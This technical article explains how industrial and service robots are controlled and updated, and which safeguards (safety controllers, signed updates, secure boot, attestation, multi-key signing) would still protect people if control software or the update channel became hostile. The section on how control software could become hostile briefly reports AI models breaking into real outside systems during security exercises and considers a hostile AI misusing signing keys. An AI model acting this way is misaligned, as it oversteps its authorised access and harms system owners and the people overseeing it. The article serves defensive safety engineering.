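# Software updates and hardware overrides in industrial and service robots

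## How a robot is controlled, from the fleet server to the motor

An industrial robot is a motor-driven machine that moves tools, parts or goods by following a program its owner can change. The familiar form is the factory arm, a chain of joints with a gripper or welding torch at the end. Driverless carriers move goods around warehouses and plants, and service robots, some humanoid, work in places like shops, hospitals and homes.

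A robot's control software determines what it does and how it moves. The manufacturer or the company that runs the robot sends much of this software over a network. Robots also come with equipment solely to prevent injury: stop buttons, gate switches, laser scanners, brakes, fences, and a safety controller. The safety controller is a separate, fault-checking computer or relay circuit that can override the control software.

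Engineers designed most of this equipment with accidents in mind, such as a broken cable, a programming mistake or a worker who walks in at the wrong moment. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned AI models, describes the traditional split between safety engineering, which deals with random faults and unintended hazards, and security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Neither field fully addresses which safeguards would still protect the people around a robot if its control software began to work against them. The answer depends on which parts can switch off which others, so this section follows a single command from the fleet server to the motor.

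### One command, step by step

When a warehouse needs a shelf moved from a storage bay to a packing station, the command starts in the fleet server, a computer on site or in the cloud that sends tasks, settings and updates to many robots. The fleet server picks a robot, works out a route and sends the robot an order wirelessly. The German car industry's association, VDA, and the machine builders' association, VDMA, define a vendor-neutral format for this order in *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). An order consists of nodes (points on the floor) and edges (the stretches between them), numbered in the sequence the robot must follow. The fleet server releases the route piece by piece, and the robot may drive only as far as the last released node.

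Several details of this format matter if someone unauthorized controls the fleet server. The server keeps the rules about which robot may use which edge and sends each robot only the edges chosen for it, so the robot has no list of its own to check them against. The format lets a robot hold a map of zones it must not enter, but the fleet server supplies that map too. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released node, so disconnecting the network does not stop it immediately. VDA expressly leaves safety requirements and cybersecurity out of the document, so whoever installs the system has to deal with both separately.

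The robot's main onboard computer works out where the robot is, plans or follows the path, and reports position and status to the fleet server. It then sends the planned movement to a motion controller, the computer or circuit board that turns a path into instructions for individual motors.

The division of labour is easiest to see in a factory arm. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues described the IRC5, a controller that the Swiss-Swedish company ABB sold for its arms. Its main computer reads the task program line by line, calculates which joint angles will put the tool at the desired point, and plans the path between points. A separate board, the axis computer, controls the joints. For as long as the arm moves, it repeatedly reads each motor's actual position from a sensor, compares it with the planned position,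 and adjusts its signal to reduce the difference.

That signal goes to the drive, the power electronics that feed current to a motor. The current produces torque, which turns the joint. A contactor, a heavy-duty electrical switch between the power supply and the motors, turns motor power on or off. The last part in the chain is the brake. On many robots, a spring presses the brake closed and an electric current holds it open, so the brake grips when power is lost.

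In a modern robot, every part of this chain above the drive runs on software. The drive itself usually runs firmware, which is software stored in a device's own memory that controls its hardware.

### The safety controller beside the path

The safety controller reads buttons, switches and scanners, and its output acts on motor power. It takes no part in moving the shelf or welding the seam. A safety function is something the controller does to prevent a specific harm, such as stopping the arm when a gate opens. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to end a danger, while a gate switch or scanner triggers a protective stop automatically.

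Quarta and colleagues found that in the IRC5, a board made mostly of simple circuits and relays did this job, and the user could not program it. The emergency stop button on the operator's handheld control unit was electrically connected to that board, as was the dead-man switch, which the operator has to keep pressed while moving the arm by hand. The board sent its state to the main computer, including whether the motors were on and whether someone had pressed the emergency stop, but its relays could block the robot directly. The motors could therefore be without power even when a bad command had passed through the main computer and the axis computer.

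The MiR250, a warehouse robot, has the same layout in a much smaller machine. The user guide from its Danish maker, MiR (2023), lists a robot computer and a motor controller for driving. It also lists a programmable safety controller and contactors for safe torque off, a function that keeps the motors from producing torque.

A relay board that cannot be programmed does one thing for its whole life, but newer equipment can be configured. According to ABB's *Product manual OmniCore E10* (2025), which covers a current controller for small arms, safety devices still connect to dedicated inputs that trigger the stops, but a technician uses a configuration tool on a PC to choose how the robot stops. Somebody else might be able to change those settings maliciously. The official grades for safety functions, performance level (PL) and safety integrity level (SIL), do not cover this risk, because they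 measure how reliably a function works when parts fail.

### Three machines

Robots differ widely in who can connect to them over a network and who can walk up to them. Three examples cover most of the range.

Several people and programs can send software to a robot arm in a fenced factory cell. Programmers write its task programs, either at the arm or on an office computer. When the arm is in automatic mode, remote clients (programs on other computers) can load, start, stop and modify those task programs, which ABB lists among the normal uses of that mode. ABB's OmniCore controllers can also connect to the company's online service, but the customer can switch that link off and the arm works without it. ABB makes the customer solely responsible for the security of the network connection.

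Hardly anyone stands near the arm while it works. The fence around it has to withstand the force of the arm, a load that flies off at full speed, and the fragments of a broken tool. People go inside to program and repair the arm. They switch it to manual mode, which normally limits the tool to 250 millimetres per second, and hold a three-position switch that stops the arm if they let go or clench their hand. The fence doesn't protect them while they are inside, so they depend on the speed limit and the switch. ABB advises doing even this work from outside the fence wherever possible.

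The MiR250 is a mobile robot that carries up to 250 kilograms, without a fence around it, through factories and warehouses that are closed to the public. Its operators control it through a web page, and other programs can control both the robot and its fleet server with HTTP requests. Commands can therefore come from the maker, the warehouse operator, whoever runs the fleet server, and any business software that someone has connected to it. Employees walk in the same aisles as the robot. They have had some instruction, and MiR wants them to wear safety shoes. Laser scanners monitor a protective field around the robot and stop it when someone steps in. The field gets longer with speed, from about 1.2 metres at around one metre per second to nearly 2.9 metres in the fastest speed band.

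The humanoid used among people is the least settled of the three designs, so this section describes a generic one with two legs, two arms, cameras, and an AI model that turns images and sound into movement. Feng and colleagues divide such machines into four layers. At the top are cloud services, which train the AI models and send out over-the-air updates, which the robot receives through a network. Below them are the models that perceive, plan and decide, then the operating system and the programs that pass messages between parts, and at the bottom the sensors and motors. The maker can therefore change how the robot makes decisions, as well as fix bugs, from a distance. The operator can give it tasks, and perhaps so can anyone who talks to it. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, which a filter that reads only text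 would miss.

Anybody might stand within arm's reach of this robot, including children, customers and people who have never seen one before. They have no training and no safety shoes. The robot also needs its motors in order to stay upright.

### How control software could become hostile

An intruder could get into the company network, the fleet server or the maker's remote-maintenance link and send the robot their own commands or programs.

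A dishonest robot maker, component maker, or employee at either could put harmful code into an ordinary update without breaking into any system. Customers would install the update because it came from the expected source.

The last possibility is an AI system that pursues its task against its operators' wishes. It might be the model inside a humanoid, or an AI agent that runs a fleet server or writes robot programs. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. This happened because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet while their instructions described a simulation. The company found that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly, but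 it found no attempt at concealment. None of the cases involved a robot.

Those incidents make it harder to assume that an AI system will stop at a boundary because someone has described the boundary to it, though they are too little to support a forecast about robots. The motive behind a hostile command makes little difference to a robot's safeguards. A contactor cuts the current in the same way whether a thief, a supplier or an AI model wrote the motor's command. The extent of the hostile party's control matters more, and three cases cover the possibilities.

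| Case | What is hostile | What still works as designed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hostile control software | The control software works against people, but cannot change the safety controller | The safety controller, with its program and settings |
| 2. Hostile update channel | Whoever controls the update channel can send correctly signed malicious software to every component it reaches | Only the parts that the update channel does not reach |
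| 3. Altered safety controller | Someone has changed the safety controller's own program or settings | Only protection that does not depend on the safety controller |

The update channel is the whole route that new software takes from the maker's build system to the robot's memory. Software is "correctly signed" if it carries the maker's digital signature, so it passes the robot's check that it came from the maker.

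The cases can overlap. If the update channel extends to the safety controller, a single hostile update can produce case 3. If the channel ends at the main computer, the same update produces only case 1. A technician with a laptop and the right password can also cause case 3 without a network. Case 3 is dangerous even when the control software has not been tampered with, because a worker who opens the gate and walks in, expecting the arm to stop, may find it still running its normal program.

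### Four questions for every safeguard

Each safeguard, from a stop button to a steel post, can face the same four questions.

1. Can software rewrite it? Nobody can update a fence over the network. The protective fields of a warehouse robot, by contrast, are entries in a configuration file. MiR warns that its published safety figures no longer apply once someone modifies that file.

2. Does it need software in order to act? A spring closes a brake without any program running. A safety controller that has to compare a speed with a limit does need a program, even if nobody ever changes it.

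3. Does software supply the signals it relies on? The MiR250 chooses the size of its protective field from its speed, which it gets from sensors on the motors. If a safety controller reads such sensors itself, hostile control software has no chance to falsify the number. If the number passes through the main computer first, a sound safety controller could make the wrong decision from a false reading.

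4. Is a stopped robot a safe robot? For an arm behind a fence the answer is usually yes, though not for somebody it has already pinned against a table. A humanoid that loses power in mid-step may fall on the person beside it.

The questions can be applied to the fleet server's remote "cancel" command. In VDA's format, the fleet server can tell a robot to drop its current order, and the robot then cancels what it can and finishes any action that does not allow interruption. This mechanism is software, so software can rewrite it. It works only if the robot's main computer is running properly, and the fleet server's only confirmation is a status message from that same computer. The command is useful against a wrong order or a traffic jam. It gives no protection in case 1, because hostile control software could ignore the message and report that the robot had stopped.

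## How software updates reach a fleet of robots

A hostile order from the fleet server affects one trip, but a hostile update replaces the programs that interpret every later order and may also change parts of the robot that orders don't affect. The danger in case 2, a hostile update channel, depends on which checks an update must pass and which components it can change.

### From the build system to the robot

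A build server compiles an update's source code, together with third-party libraries, into files the robot's processors can run, and packs them into a release with a version number. Anyone who controls the build server can add code that a review of the source would miss.

The maker then tests the release in simulation and on its own robots. Companies that build on the maker's product may test it again. Hirebotics, which supports customers' robot arms, tests each release of the arms' operating software before giving customers the download link, as Ayers explains in *How to Update the Robot Operating System (PolyScope X)*. These tests find faults in the situations the testers thought to try.

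Next the maker signs the release and stores it on a download server. Operators of large fleets often release the new version in stages, first to a test site, then to one or two working sites, and to the remaining sites only if nothing has gone wrong.

The robot, or a server near it, downloads the file. Installation normally has to wait until the robot is standing still. A robot with enough memory has two slots, usually called A and B, that can each hold a complete copy of the software. While the robot runs from slot A, the installer writes the new version to slot B, so a power cut during installation damages only the copy that isn't in use yet.

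The robot then restarts. Its bootloader, a small program that runs first and chooses which copy to start, tries slot B. A health check tests whether the programs start, the sensors and motor controllers respond, and the robot can reach its server. If the check passes, slot B becomes the default. If it fails, or the new software freezes and a watchdog timer runs out, the bootloader goes back to slot A in what engineers call a rollback.

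In *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, the developer hadiaali asked other robot builders how they avoid "bricking" a robot (leaving it unable to start). One team starts the new firmware straight after installing it but keeps the old version as the default until the new one passes its tests, so switching the power off and on before then restores the old version. The team normally leaves the bootloader alone, which reduces the risk of a faulty bootloader preventing this recovery. Another respondent recommended the same two-slot design but had not yet used it in production.

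Many robots have less protection than this. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of small factory arms, warns in *Software Updates* that cutting power during an update is likely to cause data loss and malfunction. The company doesn't support installing an older version over a newer one, so a customer who wants the old software back has to restore a backup. Arms from the South Korean company Doosan Robotics automatically return to their previous version if an update fails, and they keep a list of restore points for later use, according to the company's *Robot Update and Restore*.

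All of these mechanisms restore the old version only after the new software crashes, freezes or loses contact with something. Hostile software that starts properly and answers the health check will not cause the bootloader to switch back, and if it runs the health check itself, it can report success.

### What a staged release can catch

Suppose an operator with 10,000 robots updates 1% of them on day 0, 10% by day 1 and all of them by day 2. If a fault appears within hours and somebody is watching, the operator can halt the release while only 100 robots have the new version. If the fault first appears on day 3, all 10,000 robots already have it.

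A release note from MiR (2023) describes a fault that appears soon after updating. After some updates, a robot could not connect to several of its circuit boards, including the one that controls the brakes, even after repeated restarts. A robot in that state is easy to notice, so updating a small group first has a good chance of exposing the problem.

Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects one robot in 2,000, independently of the others, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the first 100 robots has it. The chance rises to about 39% among 1,000 robots and over 99% among 10,000. The operator will most likely learn of such a fault only after the full release.

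How much warning a late fault gives depends on what triggers it. If it appears three days after installation, the first 100 robots show it on day 3 and most of the others on day 5. That leaves some time to switch robots off or restore the old version, though every robot already carries the fault. If a calendar date triggers it, all 10,000 robots fail at the same time.

By waiting a week between groups, an operator could catch the accidental day-3 fault when only 100 robots have the update. This delay does little against someone who wrote the software to do harm, because they can program it to act after a month or on command. In case 2, they may also control the release schedule. Staged release limits the damage from accidents and from faults that show early. It can't guarantee what the software will do later, no matter how many robots have run it without trouble.

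### Why one robot needs several update paths

A robot contains several computers, and their software changes at different rates. Applications, such as the program that plans a route, change often. Installing a new version usually means restarting only that program, and restoring the old version is just as quick. The operating system changes less often, and replacing it means restarting the whole computer. The lowest layer consists of microcontrollers, small chips that each run one piece of firmware and manage a motor, a battery or a safety circuit.

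Developers use separate update procedures to handle these differences. Intel's *OTA Updates*, an older guide for builders of mobile robots, gives separate procedures for the operating system, the camera firmware and the applications. Clearpath Robotics' *Jackal Maintenance* describes a similar arrangement for the Jackal, a small wheeled robot made by the Canadian company. The robot's main computer fetches new packages with ordinary Linux commands, while its microcontroller firmware has its own update procedure.

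Microcontrollers take the most work to update. The mobile robots that hadiaali maintains receive their main software over the air, but someone has to plug in a cable for every change to the motor control and safety firmware. This is a nuisance with three robots and takes a full day with thirty. Memory is part of the reason, since a second firmware slot uses half the chip's memory for a copy that is idle most of the time. Without that slot, a bad image can leave the chip unable to respond to the computer that sent it, and someone can then fix the chip only through a direct connection.

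Several respondents suggested getting rid of the cable. The robot's main computer can send new firmware to the microcontrollers over the robot's internal wiring, as one more step in the same release. This avoids the visit and prevents untested combinations of versions. But if the main computer can rewrite the safety microcontroller, then in case 2 somebody who has taken over a cloud server can do so on all thirty robots without plugging in a cable.

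Certified safety controllers also have a formal reason for involving people. The American company Rockwell Automation makes controllers for factory machinery, and its *Firmware Upgrade Guidelines for Safety Controllers* rules out updating a controller while it is safety-locked. The international standard IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before an upgrade, to study how the change could affect the safety system. The customer reads the notes for every release between the old version and the new one, assesses the hazards of any relevant change and decides what to retest. They must also generate a new safety signature, the code that identifies the approved safety program, and check that this program still compiles correctly.

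The German company Bosch Rexroth requires a technician to update one of its safety controllers in person. Bosch Rexroth's *How To update SAFEX-C.1x firmware* (2025) describes a process that takes nearly an hour, with a laptop connected by USB cable. The controller accepts new firmware only with a key file that the company issues for that one unit, and the file names the unit's serial number and the old and new versions. A stolen key file would therefore work on only one controller. Someone inside Bosch Rexroth could issue as many key files as they liked, but a person would still have to visit each machine. The company says it plans to allow updates over Ethernet, which may remove the need for a visit.

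### How manufacturers deliver their updates

Factories often update robot arms by hand. According to Universal Robots' *Update Procedure*, a technician downloads the release, copies it to a USB stick, plugs the stick into the control box and starts the installation on the teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming the arm.

Many factories prefer not to update their robots often, since an update interrupts production and may alter a process that works. Universal Robots warns that a robot's motions might change after an update. For arms made by the Japanese company FANUC, RoboJob's *Update the robot software* describes making a backup and then deleting all programs on the robot. Robotiq, which sells palletizing equipment for Universal Robots arms, advises its customers to update only when necessary. This caution would slow the spread of both malicious updates and fixes for known security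 flaws.

Updating by USB stick is partly a matter of custom. Universal Robots' *Remote Update Guide PolyScope 5* describes an update over a network, although the company recommends it only for development or controlled environments. A USB storage device must still be in the control box, and the arm must be powered off.

In warehouses, the fleet server often determines which software version the robots run. MiR requires every robot connected to its fleet server to have the same version as the server, which customers update by uploading a file that MiR supplies through its distributors. *Installing AMR software*, from the Canadian maker OTTO Motors, sets out the same rule. The rule makes it awkward to try a new version on a tenth of the robots at a site, because the rest would no longer match the server. An operator with several warehouses can still update them one after another, but an operator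 with only one needs a separate test fleet.

Some operators put an update server on site. It connects outward to a central server, downloads each release once, stores it and passes it to the robots over the local network. The robots need no internet connection of their own, and the site's firewall can refuse all incoming connections. However, anyone who takes over the update server can offer software to every robot in the building.

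Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot, can receive over-the-air updates through the company's fleet software, Orbit, from version 5.0 onwards. Customers can run Orbit in the cloud or on their own premises, according to The Robot Report.

A robot in a private home usually has neither a technician nor a server nearby. A robot vacuum typically connects to the household's Wi-Fi and downloads new software from the maker's cloud. The Jackal also gets packages straight from its maker's server, but a trained user types the command that starts the download. With automatic updates at home, the maker chooses what the update contains and when it happens, and the owner may not notice that anything has changed. This is the fastest route for case 2 because the update doesn't have to go through a customer's employee.

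### Whether safety firmware travels in the same file

Manufacturers differ in whether their ordinary update file also changes the safety controller. If it does, a hostile release could cause case 3 as well as case 1. Some manufacturers have changed their practice.

Universal Robots puts control software and safety firmware in one release. Its *Release note Software version 3.2.xxxxx*, from about 2016, lists firmware for the arm's two safety processors beside firmware for the joints and the main control software. The company warned customers that upgrading would change the safety system and make the arm more sensitive to outside force. If this caused unwanted stops, customers could slow the arm down or, if their safety assessment allowed it, raise the force limit. Some older arms needed a new circuit board as well as the update to get one new safety feature.

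More recent releases follow the same pattern. According to Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.22.x.x* (2025), the company relaxed the check that the joints come to rest during a stop, because small movements had been causing errors after someone pressed the emergency stop. The versions covered by its *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (2026) reduced how far the arm may move during certain protective stops and let customers switch off a previously mandatory limit on the wrist's clamping force. They also reversed the meaning of the signals that the arm sends to external safety equipment over PROFIsafe, a network protocol for safety signals. These ordinary engineering changes show how much of the safety system a routine release can alter.

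For the PROFIsafe change, Universal Robots requires a safety officer to enter a password before the new safety configuration applies. However, the password screen is part of the arm's operating software, which comes from the same update file. In case 2, the password would protect people only if the safety processors verified it themselves and their own firmware were still genuine.

Doosan Robotics used to update the parts of its robot arms separately. *Doosan Cobots Software Update 3.0*, a distributor's guide by Cruz, describes three procedures: an Ethernet connection for the inverter (the arm's drive electronics), a USB stick for the main controller, and a separate cable to the safety board. Doosan has since combined them, and in its *Unified Update* a single file updates the user software, the inverter and what the company calls "safe mode". This term probably refers to the safety board's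 software, because the three items closely match the three older procedures.

MiR separates the safety configuration from the main software more clearly. Its October 2023 software release included a new safety configuration for two robot models, with different protective fields around the legs of a shelf. MiR explained that installing the release did not apply the configuration, and that a technician had to download it from the robot and load it into the safety equipment with a program from the German sensor maker SICK. The configuration has its own version number and checksums, short codes that change when anyone edits it. MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists them for customers to compare. Main software releases can include updates to other components, such as the new battery firmware in a release from MiR (2024).

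SICK's *Safety Configuration Deployment* describes a tool that copies finished configurations to many safety devices over USB or Ethernet. Customers can build the tool into automated processes, which could remove the manual step here too. SICK advertises it to companies that build mobile robots and manage fleets of them.

| Equipment | What the ordinary update changes | What a hostile update could lead to |
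|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots arms | Control software, joint firmware and the safety system | Cases 1 and 3 together |
| Doosan arms, separate updates | Main controller | Case 1, until someone also connects a cable to the safety board |
| Doosan arms, unified update | User software, drive firmware and probably the safety board | Probably cases 1 and 3 together |
| MiR robots with a separate safety configuration | Robot software and, in one release, battery firmware | Case 1, and case 3 if a technician loads a hostile configuration |

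A technician normally starts the installation on the robot arms, so the factory can choose the day, test the arm afterwards or skip the update. But the technician has no practical way to judge what is in the file, because it contains compiled code. A malicious release from the maker's own website would look like any other on the teach pendant and would pass the signature check.

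## What a signed update proves

When a robot checks the signature on an update, it confirms that somebody with the maker's signing key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. The check does not show whether the software is safe. It still stops most outsiders from installing their own updates, and several published designs make signing keys harder to misuse.

### From a file to a signature

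Signing starts with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest whether the file is ten lines of settings or a whole operating system. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given file.

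A digest alone detects only accidental damage, because someone who swaps the file can also swap the digest next to it. The maker therefore generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it builds into every robot. The signing program combines the private key with the digest to produce the signature. The robot calculates the digest of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The public key can only test signatures, so someone who reads it from a robot's memory still can't sign anything.

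The maker usually signs a short description of the update, called a manifest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, specifies the contents of a manifest in its work on Software Updates for the Internet of Things (SUIT). The manifest contains the software's digest, so one signature protects both. It also identifies the device type and component the software is for. This matters because a maker may use one key for several products, and a genuine file for the wrong product can leave a machine unable to work.

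*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, a draft of the manifest format by Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), gives the order of the checks. The device first verifies the manifest's signature, then confirms that the manifest applies to it. It fetches the software, installs it and compares the digest only after both checks. The signature travels with the file from its author, so someone who breaks into a server along the way, including a warehouse's own update server, can withhold an update but can't replace it.

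### Secure boot

Someone could still replace the software in the robot's memory after the download. Secure boot therefore repeats the check every time the robot starts. The processor first runs a short program in read-only memory, which also holds a public key or its digest. That program checks the signature on the bootloader and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system may then check the applications.

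Everything else depends on the first program, which nothing checks and nobody can correct. The next stage, the bootloader, is nearly as permanent. Moran and colleagues assume that at least a minimal part of it will never change. If the bootloader rejects the main firmware and has no second slot to fall back on, it needs a way to download a valid copy.

Secure boot covers only the files its designer included. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) points out that a manifest can protect configuration data as well as firmware. On a warehouse robot, that data could include the file that sets the size of the protective fields. Without such protection, genuine firmware could start normally and then read altered settings.

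The check also ends when a program starts. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program may never change the stored file. Restarting the robot clears the intruder's code from working memory, but secure boot then starts the same flawed program.

### Counters that refuse old versions

Every old release keeps its valid signature, even if it has known security flaws. The IETF therefore requires each manifest to carry a sequence number that increases with each new release. The robot stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any manifest with a lower one.

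This could hinder a maker that needs to withdraw a bad release. However, the sequence number belongs to the manifest, so the maker can sign the old software again under a new, higher number. Anyone who has stolen the maker's key can do the same. The automatic return to slot A after a failed update needs an exception, and the SUIT draft allows one. If the newest valid version fails, the device may start the next newest, depending on its designers' policy.

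A counter gives less protection to a robot that has spent a year in a storeroom. Its stored number is low, so the robot will accept a ten-month-old release even if the maker has since fixed a serious flaw in it. An expiry date in the manifest prevents this, provided the robot has a clock that an attacker can't set. The IETF advises makers not to put an expiry date on the last release for a product they no longer support, since there will be no newer one.

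### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a server check what software a robot is running. As the robot starts, each startup stage records the digest of the next one in protected memory. The server then sends the robot a random number. A security chip signs the recorded digests together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the digests with its list of approved releases. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.

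Uptane, an update standard for road vehicles, requires a simpler report. Each of the car's control computers signs a report containing the name, length and digests of its installed software, with a counter or one-time number. The server compares these reports with its inventory. If ordinary software on the computer writes the report, hostile software that replaced it could fill in the expected digest. Digests from the start-up stages are harder to falsify because they are already in protected memory when the hostile software starts. Moran and colleagues list these start-up digests as optional.

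A fleet operator could use attestation to find a robot whose software differs from the rest, for instance because someone connected a laptop to it. MiR's published checksums for its safety configurations allow a similar comparison by hand. Attestation does not detect case 2, a hostile update channel, because the malicious release is the official one and its digest is on the server's list.

### Splitting the authority to sign

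If one key signs everything and a server that builds releases all day has access to it, a single break-in can produce case 2. The Update Framework (TUF) reduces this risk by dividing signing among four roles with separate keys. Its core ideas come from earlier work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the kind of program the Jackal uses to fetch its software.

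| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all the roles | Use of a key that the maker has withdrawn |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | Installation of files that the maker never approved |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists | Mixing lists that were never current together |
| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot, renewed at intervals | Hiding new releases by repeating an old answer |

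The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it automatically, but a thief gains little from it. TUF forbids online keys for any role that ultimately determines which files a client may install, and advises makers to keep the root keys offline. If thieves obtain enough root keys to sign a new list, TUF calls safe recovery "nearly impossible", since the thieves may already have installed malware on the machines.

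Uptane adapts these roles to cars, which contain many small control computers. It uses two separate sources of signed information. People control the Image repository, which holds every approved release and rarely changes. The Director, an automated server, selects the release each computer in a particular car should install and signs that instruction on demand. A computer that performs full verification installs a file only if both sources list the same name, length and digests for it.

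In a warehouse, the fleet server could serve as Uptane's Director repository, and the maker's release archive as its Image repository. An intruder on the fleet server could then choose among genuine releases but couldn't add one. Release counters and hardware identifiers, which Uptane recommends in both repositories, would also rule out old versions and files for the wrong component. The design assumes that nobody controls both repositories, which is reasonable for many intruders but not for a dishonest maker that runs both.

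Small control computers may lack the memory or processing power for the full comparison. Uptane lets them check only the Director's signed list, while a more capable computer makes the full comparison before passing the file on. In a robot, the small computers would most likely be the microcontrollers for the motors and safety circuits, and the main computer would make the full comparison. If hostile control software has taken over the main computer, the Director's signature is the only signature still protecting those microcontrollers.

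SUIT lets a maker divide authority between organisations as well as between keys. A device can require one signature from the firmware's author and another from the device's operator to confirm that the firmware suits the site. It can also keep a list of who may write to which component. A robot could accept new route-planning software with the maker's signature alone, but refuse safety firmware unless the operator had signed it too. A hostile release of the control software would then produce only case 1, as long as the main computer had no other way to rewrite the safety controller.

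Moran and colleagues call the party that installs these keys and permissions the trust provisioning authority, and expect it to be the manufacturer in most cases. A manufacturer in this role may later be able to change the rules so that updates no longer need the operator's signature.

All three designs are specifications, and each maker decides whether its robots follow them. According to Feng and colleagues, companies that build AI-driven robots often treat security as an afterthought. Some humanoids have accepted unsigned firmware.

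### Two keys out of three

TUF lets a maker list several keys for one role and set a threshold, which TUF's *Roles and metadata* defines as the minimum number of those keys that must sign. Suppose three employees each hold a key and any two can approve an update. Each key has a probability *p* of being stolen over some period, independently of the others.

An attacker needs exactly two keys or all three. There are three possible pairs, and the probability of losing a particular pair while the third key stays safe is p²(1 − p). The probability of losing all three is p³. The attacker therefore obtains enough keys with probability

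3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 0.01, the first term is 0.000297 and the second is 0.000001. The total is 0.000298, or roughly 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key.

Requiring both of two keys would resist theft even better, since the chance of both being stolen is 0.0001. But losing either key would then stop all updates, including security fixes. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of this is about 2%. Under the two-of-three rule, the maker can still sign unless it loses at least two keys, and the chance of that is again about 0.0003.

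These figures hold only if the thefts are independent. Three keys in the same office or under the same administrator could all be stolen in one break-in. If such a break-in has a probability of 0.005, the attacker's total chance rises to about 0.0053, nearly eighteen times the earlier figure. Almost all of that chance comes from the shared break-in, so a fourth or fifth key in the same office would hardly help.

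An attacker may not need to steal the signing keys. The IETF warns that storing keys in security hardware isn't enough if an online server can request signatures from it, because whoever controls the server can request them too. If somebody alters the software before it is signed, honest employees will sign the altered version. For large fleets and critical devices, the IETF recommends preparing manifests in a protected environment, such as a computer with no network connection.

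The calculation is irrelevant when a hostile organisation holds all three keys. Its managers can tell two employees to sign, so the probability that it has enough keys is 1. The probability is also 1 for a hostile AI system that has permission to use two of the keys.

### What other checks could add

The IETF notes that a firmware update is by definition remote code execution, meaning that someone elsewhere decides what the device runs. If an attacker has compromised the party whose firmware a device accepts, "the possibilities for defense are limited". Malware inside a trusted package is outside Uptane's scope. Even when the maker is honest, a signed AI model could produce a dangerous movement in a situation that nobody tested, because the signature covers only the numbers in the model's file.

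One possible defence is to require a second signature from an organisation that the maker doesn't control, such as a testing laboratory or the robot's operator. Taking over the maker would then not be enough to produce case 2. The second signature's value depends on what the signer examines. If a laboratory only runs the compiled release on a few robots, it can miss software that behaves well until a chosen date, just as a staged release can. Reading the source code would reveal more, but the laboratory would need the maker's permission, engineers who understand the robot, and time. Moran and colleagues already count recertification, long supply chains and user consent among the obstacles to timely updates. Each extra day leaves known flaws unfixed. And if the laboratory closes, robots that require its signature can't accept any update until someone replaces its key.

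A laboratory that has read the source code must also check that the compiled file came from it. Reproducible builds make this possible by removing everything that varies from one compilation to the next, such as timestamps, so that anyone with the same source code and tools gets an identical file. The laboratory compiles its own copy and compares its digest with that of the maker's file. If the maker's build server has added hidden code, the digests will differ. Uptane suggests pairing its own checks with in-toto, a system that collects signed records of each step in producing a release.

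Reproducible builds take engineering work, and the maker has to show its source code to an outsider. They also can't detect harmful code in the source that reviewers miss. The method works poorly for AI models, because repeating a large training run is expensive and usually produces slightly different weights, so the digests don't match.

A public log of releases deals with a narrower danger, a special version that the maker or an intruder sends to one customer. The log's operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without others noticing. Each entry holds the digest of a release, and robots refuse any release without proof that its digest is in the log. Outsiders can then spot a release that the maker never announced. A malicious release that goes to every customer appears in the log like any other, so somebody still has to obtain and analyse the file, perhaps after the robots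 have installed it. Robots on closed factory networks would also need a way to receive the proofs.

Requiring the owner's approval is the easiest of these checks. The IETF treats any change to a device's behaviour without its owner's or operator's approval as a threat, even if the maker means well. In its example, an update removes a feature that the owner was using in a safety-critical system. An owner would also want to know beforehand about a change like Universal Robots' reversal of the signals to external safety equipment. Approval gives a factory time to see how the update works for other customers, though the factory still can't judge the compiled code. In a private home, many people will probably approve an update without considering it. As with Universal Robots' safety password, approval protects nobody if the update can rewrite the part that enforces it.

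Combining an independent signature with reproducible builds gives the most protection against a dishonest maker, but it also costs the most. Probably no one would pay for it every time a navigation program or an AI model changes. Safety controller firmware is a better candidate because it changes less often and IEC 61508 already requires an impact analysis for an upgrade. With SUIT's permissions, a robot could be set to require the second signature for that component alone.

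### Signatures that must last as long as the robot

Robots stay in service for many years, and a signature scheme may not stay secure that long. Every robot contains the maker's public key. If somebody finds a way to calculate the private key from it, they can sign updates without breaking into the maker's systems. Anyone able to deliver a file to the robots could then bring about case 2. A two-of-three rule wouldn't help if all three keys used the broken scheme.

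TUF's reference implementation defines three signature schemes, one based on RSA and two on elliptic curves, though makers may use others. Large quantum computers could eventually break both kinds. In 2021 Moran and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, this could happen by about 2030. They recommended that boot code in read-only memory use signatures built from hash functions, which should resist attacks by such computers. A robot sold in 2021 with an RSA key in its read-only memory may well still be working in 2030.

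Code-breaking can also advance without quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported that unreleased AI models had helped find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement describes the newer US post-quantum standards as unaffected, but it names no algorithm, so robot makers can't tell whether their own signatures are at risk. Switching to a newer scheme doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that was designed to withstand quantum computers but wasn't used in any production system.

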